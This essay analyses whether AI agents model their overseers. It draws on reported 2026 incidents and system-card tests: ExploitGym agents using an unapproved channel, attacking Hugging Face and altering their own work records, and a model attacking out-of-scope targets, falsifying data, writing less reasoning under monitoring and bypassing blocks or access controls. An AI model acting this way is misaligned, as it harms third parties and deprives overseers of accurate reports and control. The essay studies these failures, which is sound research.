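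In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, including copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more persistent internal model, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found an unapproved way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning.

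Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Within hours, they had found out how to produce the answers the scorer would mark correct. But a paper they had read about the benchmark led them to believe that the scorer would also examine how they got each answer. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Instead, they spent days trying to defeat the check they expected. The attack grew out of that effort, and METR concludes that its main purpose seemed to be to understand the scorer, more than to steal answers.

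A process that responds only to its controller's actions can't respond to a check that never happens. The agents' behavior depended on their estimate of the policy, which was wrong. This is the clearest evidence so far that present AI systems can model a controller and act on that model, although it came from an accident and lacked a comparison group of agents who expected lax scoring.

The incident also shows opposition, meaning that the agents wanted a control to fail. They looked for ways to mislead the scorer and alter the records of their own work, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The controls they worked against blocked them from getting a passing score, which narrows the motive but did not protect Hugging Face.

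Some agents risked their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the others. To that extent, they acted as if they shared an aim. However, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, includes the reasoning of an agent that judged the plan malicious and refused to take part.

It is hard to say how typical this was, because the investigators only studied agents that had used the unapproved channel, a small fraction of those OpenAI launched. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

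### What testers changed

OpenAI began releasing a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) includes results from two outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake, and counted how often the model attacked targets outside the exercise. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, simulated a research project on the welfare of AI models and counted how often the model falsified data.

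| What differed between runs | Result | What the comparison varied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI told Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning | Astra sometimes wrote disproportionately little reasoning | oversight |
| AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly | outside attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500 | the rule |
| Apollo explained the harm that inaccurate data would do | falsification fell from 17 in 10,000 runs to none in 20,000 | the known consequences |
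| OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra in a test with a planted, forbidden target | substantial attacks on the target fell from 55.4% of runs to none | the system |

Only the first comparison is a policy-change test. It shows that Astra took the monitor into account, which is evidence of modelling the controller. OpenAI adds that a monitor that saw only the reasoning occasionally missed misbehaviour because of the change. Astra might still have had an innocent reason to write less, such as reading the notice as a request to be brief. OpenAI could check this by telling Astra that a colleague would read its reasoning for some unrelated purpose. The effect also comes from a single evaluation, so it is weak evidence for a general tendency.

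AISI's comparison suggests that Astra attacked outside targets mostly because it interpreted vague permission broadly. Stating the rule more clearly cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%, which would be unexpected if Astra had wanted to break the rule, unless it also took the clearer wording as a sign of closer checking. Misunderstanding does not fully explain its conduct, however. In a set of runs especially likely to produce such attacks, Astra always considered what was in scope but still often went outside that scope. It frequently asked for permission, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

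Apollo's comparison is closest to the definition in *Discovering Agents*. The testers told Astra more about what its actions would lead to, and it acted differently. At the original rate, 20,000 runs would have produced about 34 falsifications. The result is evidence that the consequences affect what Astra does, and so that it has goals, but it is not evidence about oversight. An explanation of harm is also a reminder to be careful, which could account for some of the change.

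The test with the planted target shows that GPT-5.6 Sol crossed a limit it should have respected while pursuing its task. Astra's result of zero is harder to interpret because OpenAI penalises cheating in training generally, although it built this test after the Hugging Face incident and did not train Astra on copies of it.

In two other tests, OpenAI recorded what the models did after a control stopped them. When a second AI model blocked a command as unsafe, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision 5% of the time, nearly always by retrying something similar. Astra never did. When the obstacle was an ordinary warning or an access error, Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These are reactions to a controller's action, so even a passive process could produce them. They show that the models sometimes kept pursuing a goal after being stopped, and that GPT-5.6 Sol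 was somewhat willing to work against the control.

### Evaluation awareness

A system may also form a belief about oversight without being told, by noticing that its situation looks like a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness and usually measure it by looking for signs of suspicion in the system's written reasoning. According to OpenAI, Apollo found such signs in 41.1% of Astra's runs at one setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% of Astra's runs at the highest setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

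Apollo observed Astra falsifying data in 0.17% of runs, but the rate could be higher when Astra does not suspect a test. If it suspected a test in half of its runs and never falsified data in those, its rate in the other half would be 0.34%, twice the observed rate. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs. For Astra to match that rate when it does not suspect a test, it would have to suspect one in about 99.5% of its runs. It expressed suspicion far less often than that, though it may not express every suspicion, and OpenAI finds that it can do much more than earlier models without writing its reasoning down. The calculation also assumes that all runs without suspicion are alike, so it cannot rule out a system that behaves well until it has a chance of a very large gain.

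OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks to study more ordinary work. An AI monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, where "serious" means that a reasonable user would not expect the action and would strongly object to it. The monitor classified none of them as part of a broader plan. Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had expressed suspicion, so expressed suspicion doesn't explain the improvement.

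Another metric, which OpenAI calls oversight gaming, comes closer to measuring whether beliefs about oversight change behaviour. An AI model reads the system's reasoning and flags cases in which the system seems to act on its thoughts about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines the test. OpenAI warns that this judgement doesn't establish causation. A system might mention the monitor and then do what it would have done anyway. Testing for causation would require removing the monitor, or telling the system that there isn't one, and checking whether its behaviour changes.

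### Findings of low risk

Developers' overall assessments are less alarming than the incidents might suggest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rates the alignment risk of a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, as very low and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's rating of the risk as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

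Such a rating can be correct even if the system is strategic, because a system can adapt its behavior to oversight and still be unable to cause a disaster. METR likewise focused on what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, because it thinks capability limits the risk of catastrophic loss of control more than alignment does for current models. It expects alignment to matter more as models improve. So these findings don't contradict the evidence from Hugging Face, and they don't settle whether AI systems respond to oversight.

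Safety assessments depend partly on tests that an AI system could distort by responding to how it is overseen. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* makes this objection to Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model. It argues that monitors miss reasoning the model doesn't write down, that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness, and that most of the evaluators are models from the same family, which may share the model's assumptions. It concludes that some of the verdicts are too confident, but doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

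OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. The evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it was told to try, so it demonstrates an ability but is weak evidence about Astra's aims. The ability still matters, because the more easily a system can escape notice, the weaker its clean record is as evidence of its aims.

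### Rewards, imitation and artificial tests

Training might explain the cheating even if the systems don't think about their controllers. If training rewards a passing score, it strengthens whatever habits lead to one, including exploiting the scorer. A system with only such habits would exploit weaknesses like those it met in training, but it wouldn't respond to a new announcement about checking. Such habits may account for a good part of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

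Rewards are a poorer explanation of the Hugging Face incident, because the agents acted on what they had read about one particular scorer. Rewards may have taught them the general habit of working out how a scorer operates, but in that case rewards explain how the agents became strategic. METR wants independent investigators to examine whether such misbehaviour comes from specific training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If it does, developers may be able to change the rewards responsible. Rewards could also explain good results, since Astra may have learned to avoid the kinds of cheating that its developers can detect.

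The agents may also be imitating characters from their training data. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many accounts of hackers and of machines that outwit their guards. One agent reacted to the other agents' messages with "OH MY GOD!", as a character in a film might. If some of the written reasoning is a performance, it is poor evidence of why an agent acted. However, an agent that plays a schemer convincingly has to respond to its controllers, which makes it strategic by the definition used here. Imitation matters more for predicting what the agent will do elsewhere, because the agent may stop playing the role when the setting changes. A tester could repeat the policy-change test in dull office language, with the same facts about oversight, and see whether the effect remains.

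Many of the scenarios were also artificial. OpenAI chose the hardest tasks for its test with the planted target, and AISI simulated the whole internet. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might not be real, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in it. If it attacks only what it correctly takes to be a simulation, its 60 attacks in 499 runs are weak evidence of what it would do on real networks. But AISI notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated during real security incidents. Artificial tests can also understate the danger if a system behaves better when it suspects it is being tested.

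OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks is less artificial and probably a better guide to everyday work. In the serious cases OpenAI describes, Astra bypassed an access control to finish a job, or gave an automated helper more permissions than the helper needed. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour of this kind to eagerness to complete the task and too liberal a reading of instructions. This behaviour is evidence that Astra has goals, but Astra could behave this way without a model of its controller.

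OpenAI could use the same replay to test the effect of a policy change by telling the model, in otherwise identical tasks, that people review 1%, 20% or 50% of its work. The three rival explanations give little reason to expect the model's behaviour to change with the announced rate in a setting unlike those used in training. Serious flags are so rare that even if their frequency halved, a test with 54,218 tasks at each review rate might not detect it. But the monitor raised minor flags in 13.6% of Astra's tasks, which is often enough to detect a small change.
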